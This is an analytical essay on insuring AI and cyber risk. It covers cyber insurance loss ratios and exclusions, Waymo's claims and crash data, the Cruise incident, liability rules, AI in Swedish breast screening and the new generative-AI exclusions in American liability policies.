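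In August 2022 Lloyd's tightened the wording on state-backed attacks in standalone cyber policies. Some brokers objected. According to United Policyholders' *Merck's $1.4 billion cyberattack claim*, James Burns of the insurer CFC replied that the new wording was meant only for attacks that "destroy a nation's ability to function", and that companies such as Merck should have had clear cover. An exclusion based on the scale of the damage is closer to what insurers fear. But after an attack, someone still has to decide whether a government was behind it and whether the damage was bad enough for the exclusion to apply, and each side will have a lot of money at stake.

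### How well insurers priced the risk

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together American state regulators, has collected cyber insurance results since 2016. The figures below for 2017 to 2021 are averages for the 20 largest insurance groups, from its *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2022). Those for 2024 and 2025 come from the rating agency AM Best and cover the industry, so the two sets are only roughly comparable.

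| Year | US loss ratio |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% |
| 2018 | 35.3% |
| 2019 | 44.6% |
| 2020 | 66.9% |
| 2021 | 66.4% |
| 2024 | 48.7% |
| 2025 | 53.0% |

Trout thinks insurers have priced cyber risk fairly well. He regards a loss ratio between 40% and 60% as a typical target, and notes that the ratio was only 32.4% in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack. He concludes that insurers had successfully priced in such attacks.

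The 2017 figure is weak evidence for this, because property insurers bore most of the NotPetya loss. Only about $300 million fell on cyber policies worldwide, mostly for Merck's losses. American cyber premiums came to $1.89 billion that year, so if cyber policies had covered the whole $3 billion, claims from this one attack would have exceeded those premiums by more than half. Most of the economic damage from large cyberattacks has been uninsured. According to Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, the WannaCry attack of the same year did $4 billion of damage but cost insurers only $50–60 million.

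#### The losses of 2020 and 2021

Trout blames the pandemic for the jump in 2020. Employees suddenly worked from home on poorly protected computers, and criminals took advantage of the confusion. He therefore counts the losses as a failure to foresee the effects of a pandemic, not as a failure to price cyber risk.

But the loss ratio had already risen by about a quarter in 2019, before the pandemic. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020 and say it surprised insurers. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* projects a final loss ratio of 37% for policies sold at Lloyd's in 2015 and 129% for those sold in 2019. Some of the 2019 policies ran well into 2020, so the 129% figure includes claims from the pandemic.

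Insurers were also slow to raise prices. In 2020 they had 21% more policies in force than a year earlier, but the average price rose by only 0.38% (NAIC, 2021). Loss ratios varied widely between insurers. In 2021 AIG's was 130.6% and Arch's was 9.2%, although both faced the same pandemic and the same ransomware gangs. Luck and different customers could explain some of that gap, but some insurers probably also chose their customers more carefully. Most likely, ransomware was already growing, the pandemic made it worse, and insurers competing for business had left themselves little margin.

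Insurers corrected this quickly. Total premiums for standalone cyber policies rose 95% in 2021 while the number of policies rose 32%, so the average price went up by almost half. Insurers often cut coverage limits to between $1 million and $3 million, even for existing customers, and set lower limits for ransomware. The loss ratio barely moved that year because insurers earn each premium gradually over the life of the policy, but it later fell.

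#### CrowdStrike and the present market

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. This was an accident rather than an attack, and it struck many policyholders at once, as a faulty update to a popular AI model might. Trout cites estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses. Worldwide cyber premiums were nearly $15 billion that year, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), so the losses equaled about 3% to 10% of premiums. Cyber insurers handled the outage comfortably, but they might not have if the computers had stayed down for weeks.

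US cyber insurance prices were falling before the outage and kept falling after it. The first quarter of 2026 was the eighth in a row with price cuts, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Claims by third parties, such as customers suing over stolen data, are rising and take longer to settle, so the final cost of recent policies isn't known yet. Insurers raised prices at once after the ransomware surge, but they are now cutting them while the loss ratio climbs.

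AM Best counts $7.5 billion of American cyber premiums in 2025, up from $7.1 billion, but considers the market flat because one insurer moved existing business into the United States from abroad. According to Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026), the credit rating agency Fitch Ratings reports growth of nearly 11% and attributes it to more policies. Worldwide, premiums passed $16 billion, and the business remains profitable.

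A profitable decade shows that insurers can price ordinary attacks, or at least correct their prices in time. As with nuclear cover, it shows much less about whether they can price catastrophes. Trout cites an estimate by the cyber insurer Coalition that the worst American event in 250 years would cost insurers $30 billion, more than three years of American premiums. Any given decade has a 96% chance of passing without such an event.

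*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) is more optimistic about this history. Cyber insurers had little claims data when they started, so they imagined specific disasters, modelled how losses would add up across their customers, and bought reinsurance. Zhu thinks insurers can do the same for AI agents. This account of the market's growth is fair, but no event has yet tested the models on the kind of loss they were built for. Cyber insurers also depend on a few reinsurers. They passed 50–65% of global cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2022, and NAIC reports that five reinsurers write about 62% of cyber reinsurance. If one or two of them withdrew after a disaster, many insurers would have to cut back their cyber coverage at the same time.

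### Whether policyholders became safer

In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to grow the cyber insurance market. The government hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and reward companies for taking them, as fire insurers do with sprinklers. Insurers could also update their requirements every year, far faster than Congress could pass a law.

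Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this mostly didn't happen. An insurer usually asks a company to fill in a long questionnaire about its security. The company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. Inspecting a large company's network properly takes time and rare expertise, and brokers and customers press insurers to keep the process simple. An insurer that insists on more may lose the business to a rival. Most insurers therefore base the premium on revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays about the same as before.

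Insurers also learned less from claims than the government had hoped. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that when the lawyers an insurer supplies keep a breach investigation's findings out of written reports, even the insurer may lack a reliable record of which safeguards the victim had in place. Without that record, the insurer can hardly work out which precautions prevent attacks.

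#### Multi-factor authentication

The best counterexample is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. It stops many criminals who have stolen or guessed a password. Many insurers began to require it for cover, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their nervousness about cyber risk with making it standard across industry. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers often require it, but note that a company may switch it on for most accounts and forget some old ones, and an attacker needs only one unprotected account.

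It is hard to say how much the requirement reduced claims. NAIC's 2022 report linked a fall in the frequency of ransomware losses to better security among policyholders. Its 2025 report said that average ransom payments by American clients of the broker Aon fell 77% in 2024, and attributed this to better security and negotiation. But American insurers reported almost 40% more cyber claims that year than in 2023. None of these figures separates the effect of authentication from that of better backups or victims' growing refusal to pay. Measuring that effect would mean comparing companies whose insurers required authentication with similar companies that faced no such requirement, and even then many companies would have adopted it without being asked.

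Similarly, Schwarcz and Wolff show convincingly that insurers rarely measure a company's security well, but they don't show how often insured companies suffer attacks compared with uninsured ones. Insurers may also use security to decide whom to cover, and revenue to decide what to charge. In that case, insurance would push careless companies up to a minimum standard but give no company a reason to exceed it. That seems the most plausible reading of the evidence on authentication.

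#### Profit without prevention

A hypothetical insurer shows how cyber insurance can make money without reducing harm. It covers 1,000 similar companies. Each has a 2% chance a year of an attack that costs it $5 million, and each pays $40,000 for a policy with a limit of $1 million. Then criminals double their attacks, and the insurer can respond in several ways:

| Situation | Attacks a year | Total harm | Premiums | Claims paid | Loss ratio |
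|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 20 | $100m | $40m | $20m | 50% |
| Attacks double | 40 | $200m | $40m | $40m | 100% |
| Insurer doubles its price | 40 | $200m | $80m | $40m | 50% |
| Insurer halves the limit | 40 | $200m | $40m | $20m | 50% |
| Insurer's security rules halve attacks | 20 | $100m | $40m | $20m | 50% |

Any of the three responses brings the loss ratio back to 50%, but only the security rules reduce the harm. Doubling the price is simpler and leaves the insurer with $40 million after claims instead of $20 million, if its customers stay. In 2021 real insurers raised prices, cut limits and examined security more closely. The loss ratio can't show how much each change contributed to the recovery.

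Exclusions have an even larger effect. Suppose a shared cloud service also has a 1-in-100 chance each year of failing and costing each of the 1,000 companies $5 million. With a limit of $1 million per company, the insurer would owe $1 billion, or 25 years of premiums. If it excludes this event, it stays profitable and the companies bear the whole $5 billion. Cyber insurers have similarly excluded some state-backed attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. Excluding such events is sensible for an insurer, which couldn't pay anyway, but it leaves the insurer with no reason to help prevent the largest disasters.

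Low limits at least leave companies a reason to be careful, as partial cover does in Shavell's example. With a $1 million limit, each company still stands to lose $4 million of its own money in an attack.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require companies to report AI incidents and test their systems, rather than wait for insurers to collect the data. Congress waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. They admit that regulators also don't know which AI safeguards work best. Reporting would help regulators find out and give insurers better data, so it is equally useful to supporters and critics of the insurance model.

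Many AI failures are accidents, which should make them easier to insure against than cyberattacks, because attackers change their methods to get around new safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff think this will make little difference where AI systems change too quickly for past claims to predict future ones. They make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough for insurers to build reliable models.

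## Self-driving cars and AI in medicine

Waymo has now driven far enough to test the exception that Schwarcz and Wolff make for self-driving cars. The company, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. Medicine is a harder case. AI systems help doctors read breast scans and suggest diagnoses, and their mistakes can injure people as badly as a crash can. Delaying the use of AI also does harm in both fields, because human drivers kill people and human radiologists miss cancers.

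### Claims against Waymo

Most studies of road safety count crashes in police reports, but drivers don't report all of them. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re counted liability claims instead. According to Insurance Journal (2023), they considered claims a fuller record because claims are more frequent and the reporting standards are more consistent. Their baseline for human drivers came from over 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles of private driving between 2016 and 2021, adjusted for the zip codes where Waymo's taxis operated.

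*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that Waymo's taxis had 0.78 property claims per million miles over 3.8 million miles, 76% fewer than the 3.26 for human drivers. They had no injury claims. The property figure is based on only about three claims, where human drivers would have had about 12 over the same distance.

Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, gives the number of claims behind the result:

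| Type of claim | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | about 75 | 88% | 77% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | about 25 | 92% | 71% to 99% |

The human counts are calculated backward from the published reductions. The intervals are approximate because they treat claims as independent events and the human baseline as exact. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with newer cars only, which have better safety equipment.

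Waymo supplied its own claims data, and it says the second study is still in peer review. The baseline includes drunk and exhausted drivers but not professional taxi drivers, so the comparison is with ordinary traffic, which is easier to improve on than a good driver. Liability claims also depend on who was to blame. A Waymo taxi records a crash from every side, which helps the company defeat a false claim that a human driver might have had to settle. These recordings, and not safer driving, could therefore account for part of the reduction in claims.

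Waymo's crash figures avoid that last problem because they count crashes regardless of fault. They are also more recent. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas:

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
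| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. The benchmark is adjusted upward for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The comparison covers city streets but not motorways, and none of these cities gets much snow. None of this looks large enough to reverse the result. Waymo had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark.

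The company says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone. At the national rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive roughly 270 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the human one.

### A driver that changes with every update

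Past claims are a fair guide to future claims for human drivers, because the population of drivers changes slowly. But each new version of Waymo's software may drive differently from the last, and Waymo's published figures pool all the versions.

Jang tries to price Waymo's liability with credibility theory, which gives a weight *Z* to the customer's own record and 1 − *Z* to the average of similar customers. In the classic version, *Z* = *w*/(*w* + *K*), where *w* is the amount of experience (here, miles) and *K* is large when a customer's results are noisy or when customers hardly differ. As miles accumulate, *Z* approaches 1 and the insurer relies more on the customer's own record.

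Jang gives a city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, based on 648 crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. If a city has had 4 crashes per million miles and the average elsewhere is 6, an insurer would expect between 5.1 and 5.8 next year, depending on the weight. Dividing the data further by software version and neighbourhood leaves very few crashes in each group.

A new city is harder to forecast for because it has no local record. Jang's model uses roads, pedestrians and human crash rates to learn which neighbourhoods are alike, so a forecast for Miami can draw more on data from the places most like it. Jang calculates that it would take about 12 cities to detect the model's advantage over simpler methods.

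Insurers also pay for fewer crashes than companies report. Companies have to report any contact that damages property, and in 41% of Waymo's reported crashes the vehicles' speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Jang's data have about 5.6 crashes per million miles, while Di Lillo and colleagues' study had about 0.4 liability claims per million miles. An insurer has to estimate how many reported crashes will lead to claims and how much each claim will cost.

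### The British rule

After a self-driving car crashes, the victim may not know whether to blame the car's owner, its manufacturer or the company that wrote the software. Proving a defect in the software could take years and require expert witnesses. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anybody was negligent. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

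For example, if a software fault injures a cyclist and the damages are £2 million, the motor insurer pays the cyclist and then tries to recover the money from the developer. If it proves the fault, the developer or its insurer bears the cost; if not, the motor insurer bears it and will charge more in future. A passenger in the self-driving car can claim too. Compensation falls if the victim was partly to blame, and the insurer can refuse to pay an owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update. Otherwise, the dispute about fault is between companies that can afford lawyers.

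Insurance Business' *Google joins line up of London robotaxi launches* expects motor insurers to remain the first to pay third-party claims in London. *Waymo's London entry*, by the British law firm Weightmans, emphasises that liability is moving from drivers to software developers and manufacturers. The two accounts are compatible if the first describes who pays initially and the second who pays in the end. But insurers may find it difficult to recover the money from developers and manufacturers, because British product liability law lets a producer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of new AI systems will probably use this defence.

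Germany reaches a similar result in a different way. Allianz's *Liability and Safety* says that German lawmakers kept strict liability for automated cars and changed only the limits on compensation. The insurer also wants a Europe-wide database of accidents that happen while cars drive themselves, since the data often show what went wrong. Without the data, an insurer that has paid a victim has to rely on the developer for evidence that the developer was at fault.

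In September 2026 Allianz agreed to insure Waymo's planned European robotaxis. According to Browning's *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (2026), the plans cover fleet insurance and general and product liability. Hübner's *Allianz versichert fahrerlose Waymo-Taxis in Europa* (2026) reports that the deal initially runs for three years and that Waymo wants to start commercial service in Munich at the end of 2027. According to ECO's *Allianz vai segurar robotáxis da Waymo em Munique e Londres* (2026), Allianz favours the British approach, in which motor insurance pays the victim first and the companies settle the final cost later.

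With a robotaxi, that later settlement may hardly matter. Waymo both operates the taxis and develops the software, so if Allianz covers both the fleet and the product, recovering the money would only move it from one Allianz policy to another. Waymo's incentive to write safer software then has to come from the premium and any share of each loss it bears itself. This arrangement is simpler than private ownership, where the owner buys the insurance but can't inspect or change the software.

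### The cost of waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, tried to estimate what society loses by waiting for better self-driving cars. Their study, *The Enemy of Good*, compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* says their model covered 500 scenarios, which differed in when the cars arrived, how fast people adopted them and how quickly they improved.

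Introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives in nearly all scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Kalra told Fronteras Desk in *Waiting For Perfect Self-Driving Cars Could Cost Lives* that it reached half a million in some scenarios.

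The benefit of allowing self-driving cars early depends on how their use affects later safety. Suppose that about 40,000 people die on American roads each year and that self-driving cars could do a tenth of the driving, which accounts for 4,000 of those deaths. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600. If the better cars will arrive in ten years regardless, allowing the weaker ones now saves 4,000 lives in the meantime. If experience on the road brings the better cars forward by five years, allowing the weaker ones now saves 20,000 lives over the same period, mostly because the better cars arrive sooner.

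If an early accident turned the public against the technology and delayed the better cars by two years, the delay would result in 7,200 additional deaths, more than the weaker cars could have prevented in the whole decade. In Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Groves warned that if the public wasn't ready for deaths, the technology might "get put on ice for 20 years".

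The choice that RAND studied hasn't really arisen, because Waymo ran small fleets for years instead of putting millions of slightly safer cars on the road. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes now falls between RAND's two stricter thresholds, although those thresholds were for deaths. In the first half of 2026, it drove about 92 million miles in its four oldest areas, which is still only about one in every 18,000 miles driven in the US. Waymo cites the RAND study as a reason not to wait for perfection, but its own record is a better argument for expansion. Its cars are already much safer, so the argument doesn't depend on guesses about how fast they will improve.

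### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by first showing officials a video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and hadn't told officials about the dragging. Cruise withdrew its cars across the country, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024 General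 Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It blamed the cost of expanding in a competitive market, so the accident was only one of the causes.

Cruise reportedly settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million. Liability insurance is designed to pay sums like that, but it wouldn't have replaced the permit or the investment. The regulator's power to stop the fleet gave Cruise a much stronger reason to be careful, and to be candid afterwards, than any plausible premium. But the suspension also halted a service that some people wanted, whereas an insurer could have raised the price and let the cars continue. Setting a premium can't resolve whether officials could still trust what Cruise told them, and whether the suspension was right depends mostly on that.

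The settlement also shows a limit of the claims studies, which count claims but don't measure their size. If the average property claim costs $6,000 and the average ordinary injury claim $50,000, then at the rates in the 25.3-million-mile study, Waymo's claims would cost about 0.6 cents a mile, against 6.7 cents for human drivers. One $10 million settlement every 271 million miles would add 3.7 cents a mile, about six times the cost of Waymo's ordinary claims. Human drivers also cause terrible injuries, but many have few assets to collect and carry small policies, so their victims recover less than a victim of Alphabet's car, who can expect full payment. The number of injury claims could therefore fall by 90% while an insurer's cost per mile fell much less.

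The public reaction was smaller than Groves feared, since Waymo kept its permits and expanded. But serious accidents still happen. American regulators have been investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Weightmans' *Waymo's London entry and the Santa Monica collision's implications for insurers* treats the collision as the kind of loss insurers must now model.

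### Breast screening in Sweden

The best estimate of what patients lose when a hospital goes without AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women attending routine breast screening to one of two methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software scored each scan for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read each low-risk or medium-risk scan, and two read each high-risk scan.

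The first results covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.1 for the standard method. Chance could just about explain the difference, and the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection hadn't got worse. Each method wrongly recalled 1.5% of women.

The later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 found without it. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and false alarms did not rise significantly. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that the AI was finding dangerous cancers early, though some might never have caused harm. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*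 counts detecting such harmless cancers as a drawback, because the women have treatment they didn't need.

A better measure of missed cancers is the number of interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. The AI group had 12% fewer. The trial showed that AI wasn't meaningfully worse on this measure, which was its purpose, but the 12% difference was too small to prove that AI was better. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI.

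Based on the trial's figures, a programme that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 more cancers at screening with the software and need about 880,000 fewer readings out of two million. Refusing the software would mean losing both benefits. The number of deaths it would prevent is unknown, since finding a cancer earlier doesn't always change the outcome. The time saved may matter just as much in places short of radiologists.

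A large German study found a similar increase, from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000, though it did not assign women at random. Hospitals partly control how much time is saved. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of trials and other studies, notes that whoever runs the system decides which scores count as low risk. An insurer would have to examine these settings as well as the software, because two hospitals could use the same product and run quite different risks.

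### Who is liable when a doctor uses AI

If the Swedish method misses a woman's cancer, she might argue that a second radiologist would have seen it. She could be right, even though the method misses no more cancers overall than two radiologists do. The women who benefit don't know that standard reading would have missed their cancers, so nobody credits the hospital. A hospital can therefore reduce total harm and still face a new kind of lawsuit.

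Courts usually ask whether the doctor gave the care that a competent doctor would have given. The law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out in 2019 what this means for American doctors who use AI. There are four ways in which a patient can come to harm:

| The AI recommends | The doctor | Why the patient is harmed | Doctor's likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | follows it | Standard care was wrong for this patient | Probably not liable |
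| Standard care | overrides it | Standard care would have worked | Probably liable |
| Unusual care | follows it | The unusual care was wrong | Probably liable |
| Unusual care | overrides it | The unusual care would have worked | Probably not liable |

Doctors are legally safest giving standard care, whatever the AI recommends. That protects patients from bad advice but also discourages doctors from using AI where it could help most, in recognising that a patient needs unusual care. This will change if using an AI tool itself becomes standard care, since a doctor could then be negligent for ignoring it. The software also leaves a record. If it marked a shadow on a scan, the radiologist dismissed it, and the shadow turned out to be cancer, the patient's lawyer could use the record as evidence that the software had detected it.

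The hospital may be liable for its employees' mistakes, for choosing a poor tool or for setting it up badly. A patient can also sue the developer, but American courts have often doubted whether software counts as a product, and the developer may reply that the doctor made the final decision. A new European Union directive treats software sold from 9 December 2026 as a product. Patients there will still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, although courts will be able to presume either when the technical evidence is too complex. Contracts between the developer and the hospital can then shift the cost from one to the other.

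Malpractice insurance, which doctors and hospitals buy against claims of negligence, generally covers a doctor's mistake whether or not software contributed to it. Most medical AI losses therefore fall under silent cover for now. American malpractice insurers have mainly responded by advising doctors to check the software's output, write down why they disagreed with it, and make sure that somebody has tested it on patients like theirs. This advice is sensible and costs little, but similar advice did little when insurers sent it to company directors. A system that treated patients without a clinician might fall outside the policy, which insures the professional services of a person or a hospital.

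Many American malpractice policies cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. This lets an insurer raise its price, or exclude AI, as soon as claims start to arrive. A hospital may then lose its cover for mistakes it has already made but doesn't know about.

### Why some insurers refuse medical AI

A specialist insurer such as Armilla, which declines to cover medical diagnostics, would be insuring the AI system itself and couldn't rely on a long record of claims against doctors. It might not know for years whether it had charged enough, because a missed cancer may take two years to appear and a lawsuit may take several more. By then the developer will have replaced the software, so the claim will be weak evidence of the risk from the version the insurer is then covering. A single severe injury can also cost millions of dollars, a large loss for a young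 insurer with few customers.

It is also hard to tell whether the software caused a patient's harm. Sick people often get worse even with good care, so the insurer has to work out whether the software was wrong, whether the doctor relied on it, and whether a correct diagnosis would have helped. These disputes are expensive even when the insurer wins.

These problems are worse for AI that offers therapy or emotional support. Its users may already be at high risk of suicide, and an insurer would need to know how many would have died without the chatbot. Parents of teenagers who killed themselves have sued chatbot companies in the United States, and juries are likely to sympathise with them. There may be no clinician to notice a dangerous conversation, and the same flaw could affect thousands of users. Some of these products may still help people who can't find or afford a therapist, and an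 insurer's refusal to cover them isn't a measure of that benefit.

Insurers' refusals are easier to defend for a chatbot than for AI in breast screening. AI screening has been tested in a large randomised trial, the scans can be counted, the rate of human error is known, and a radiologist still reads each scan. An insurer that rejects all medical diagnostics is probably avoiding the cost of telling good products from bad ones. That is reasonable for a small company, but it doesn't show that the whole field is uninsurable.

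### What an insurer can measure

The differences between these risks are mostly differences in what an insurer can observe:

| | Robotaxis | AI in breast screening | Open-ended diagnosis or therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | Miles | Scans | Unclear, since conversations vary so much |
| When the loss appears | Usually at once | Up to two years later | Perhaps years later, or never |
| Evidence of the cause | Sensor recordings | The old scan and the software's score | Conversations and disputed medical histories |
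| Human baseline | Crash and claims data | Standard reading in a trial | Rarely available |
| Control of updates | One company controls the fleet | The developer updates, the hospital sets thresholds | The developer updates, and users find new uses |

Prompt losses help an insurer detect changes in risk only if there are enough of them. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 15 million miles a month in its four oldest areas and could expect about 10 injury crashes a month there. If a software update doubled the crash rate, the monthly total would be about three standard deviations above normal, and the insurer could notice within a month. A 20% increase would take about a year to detect, and Waymo would have changed the software again by then.

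Suppose a hospital screens 20,000 women a year, and about 1.7 per 1,000 normally develop an interval cancer. It would expect 34 such cancers among them over two years. If a software update raised that number by 20%, the hospital would see about 41, which could easily be chance. An insurer covering 20 such hospitals with the same software would expect 680 and see 816, more than five standard deviations above the expected number. By pooling the hospitals' records, the insurer could detect a fault that no single hospital could, but only after two years, when 400,000 women would already have had the scan.

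Control over updates is valuable because a company can stop the damage from a faulty one. If an update made Waymo's taxis ten times as likely to injure someone, the four areas would have about three injury crashes a day instead of one every three days, and the company could ground the fleet the same evening. The losses would be correlated but affordable. If self-driving cars with the same software did a tenth of all American driving, they would have about 600 injury crashes on an ordinary day, and the same fault would raise that to about 6,000. The insurer would then need far more capital for the same risk per mile, as it did when 100 hospitals shared one model.

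## Why ordinary business insurers are excluding AI

Most businesses that use AI use it for tasks such as answering customers, drafting contracts, screening job applicants or estimating the cost of a new roof. Nobody counts these uses the way Waymo counts miles, and insurers often don't know about them. Until recently, insurers usually covered them anyway because their policies didn't mention AI. Many American insurers now have permission to remove that cover, but nobody has counted how many policies have lost it.

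### The new exclusions

The main policy at stake is commercial general liability. Its Coverage A pays when a business injures somebody or damages their property. Coverage B pays for what insurers call personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. Many American insurers take their wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them, along with a wider one that the insurer W.R. Berkley wrote for itself:

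| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products sold and jobs completed | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
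| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, professional mistakes, managers of benefit plans | Claims arising out of nearly any use of AI |

Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes ISO's definition of generative AI, which covers any system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". The words "arising out of" broaden the exclusion further. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives the example of an error in an AI-assisted drawing that contributes to a structural failure. The insurer might refuse the claim even if the contractor's staff had reviewed and approved the drawing. An insurer could make the same argument against a contractor that used AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job.

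Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* reproduces the exclusion's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would include spam filters and much of the software that banks have used for years to score loan applicants. The word "alleged" means Berkley could invoke the exclusion because a plaintiff's complaint mentioned AI, even if the insured company hadn't used any.

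AI exclusions give plaintiffs a reason to leave AI out of their complaints, since they usually want the defendant's insurer to pay. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* explains that cover depends more on the legal nature of the claim than on the technology behind it. A rejected job applicant who sues over a biased hiring tool has an employment claim, while a customer who sues over a defect in the same tool has a claim about a faulty product. If lawyers avoid mentioning AI, insurers will learn less about how often it causes losses.

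Courts may not apply the exclusions as broadly as insurers wrote them. American judges generally read exclusions narrowly, and if any part of a lawsuit might be covered, the insurer usually has to defend the whole suit. Policyholder Pulse, which takes the policyholder's side, adds that courts dislike exclusions that leave customers with little of the cover they paid for. That argument will get stronger as businesses use AI in more of their work. The new exclusions might also help policyholders claim under older policies, because an insurer that needed an AI exclusion in 2026 will find it harder to argue that its 2023 policy never covered AI. No leading case has settled these questions yet.

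### Filings and policies in force

An insurer generally has to file a new exclusion with a state's regulator before using it in standard policies. CSIS cites an April 2026 report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion at the next renewal but doesn't require it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusion. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a spokesman later said that AIG adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Some filings may therefore reflect routine more than a decision about AI.

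The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that the marketplace found 4,078 filing records in 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and classed 2,369 of them as in force. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* also gives the figure 2,369, but as the number of exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026.

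Under either description, the figure counts filings. A filing "in force" probably means the insurer may now add the exclusion to policies in that state, whether it has added it to all of them or to none. The number also grows quickly because insurers file state by state. CSIS says more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. If 60 insurers each filed one form in 49 states, they would produce 2,940 records. Bloomberg Law calls the rollout so far limited, and a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

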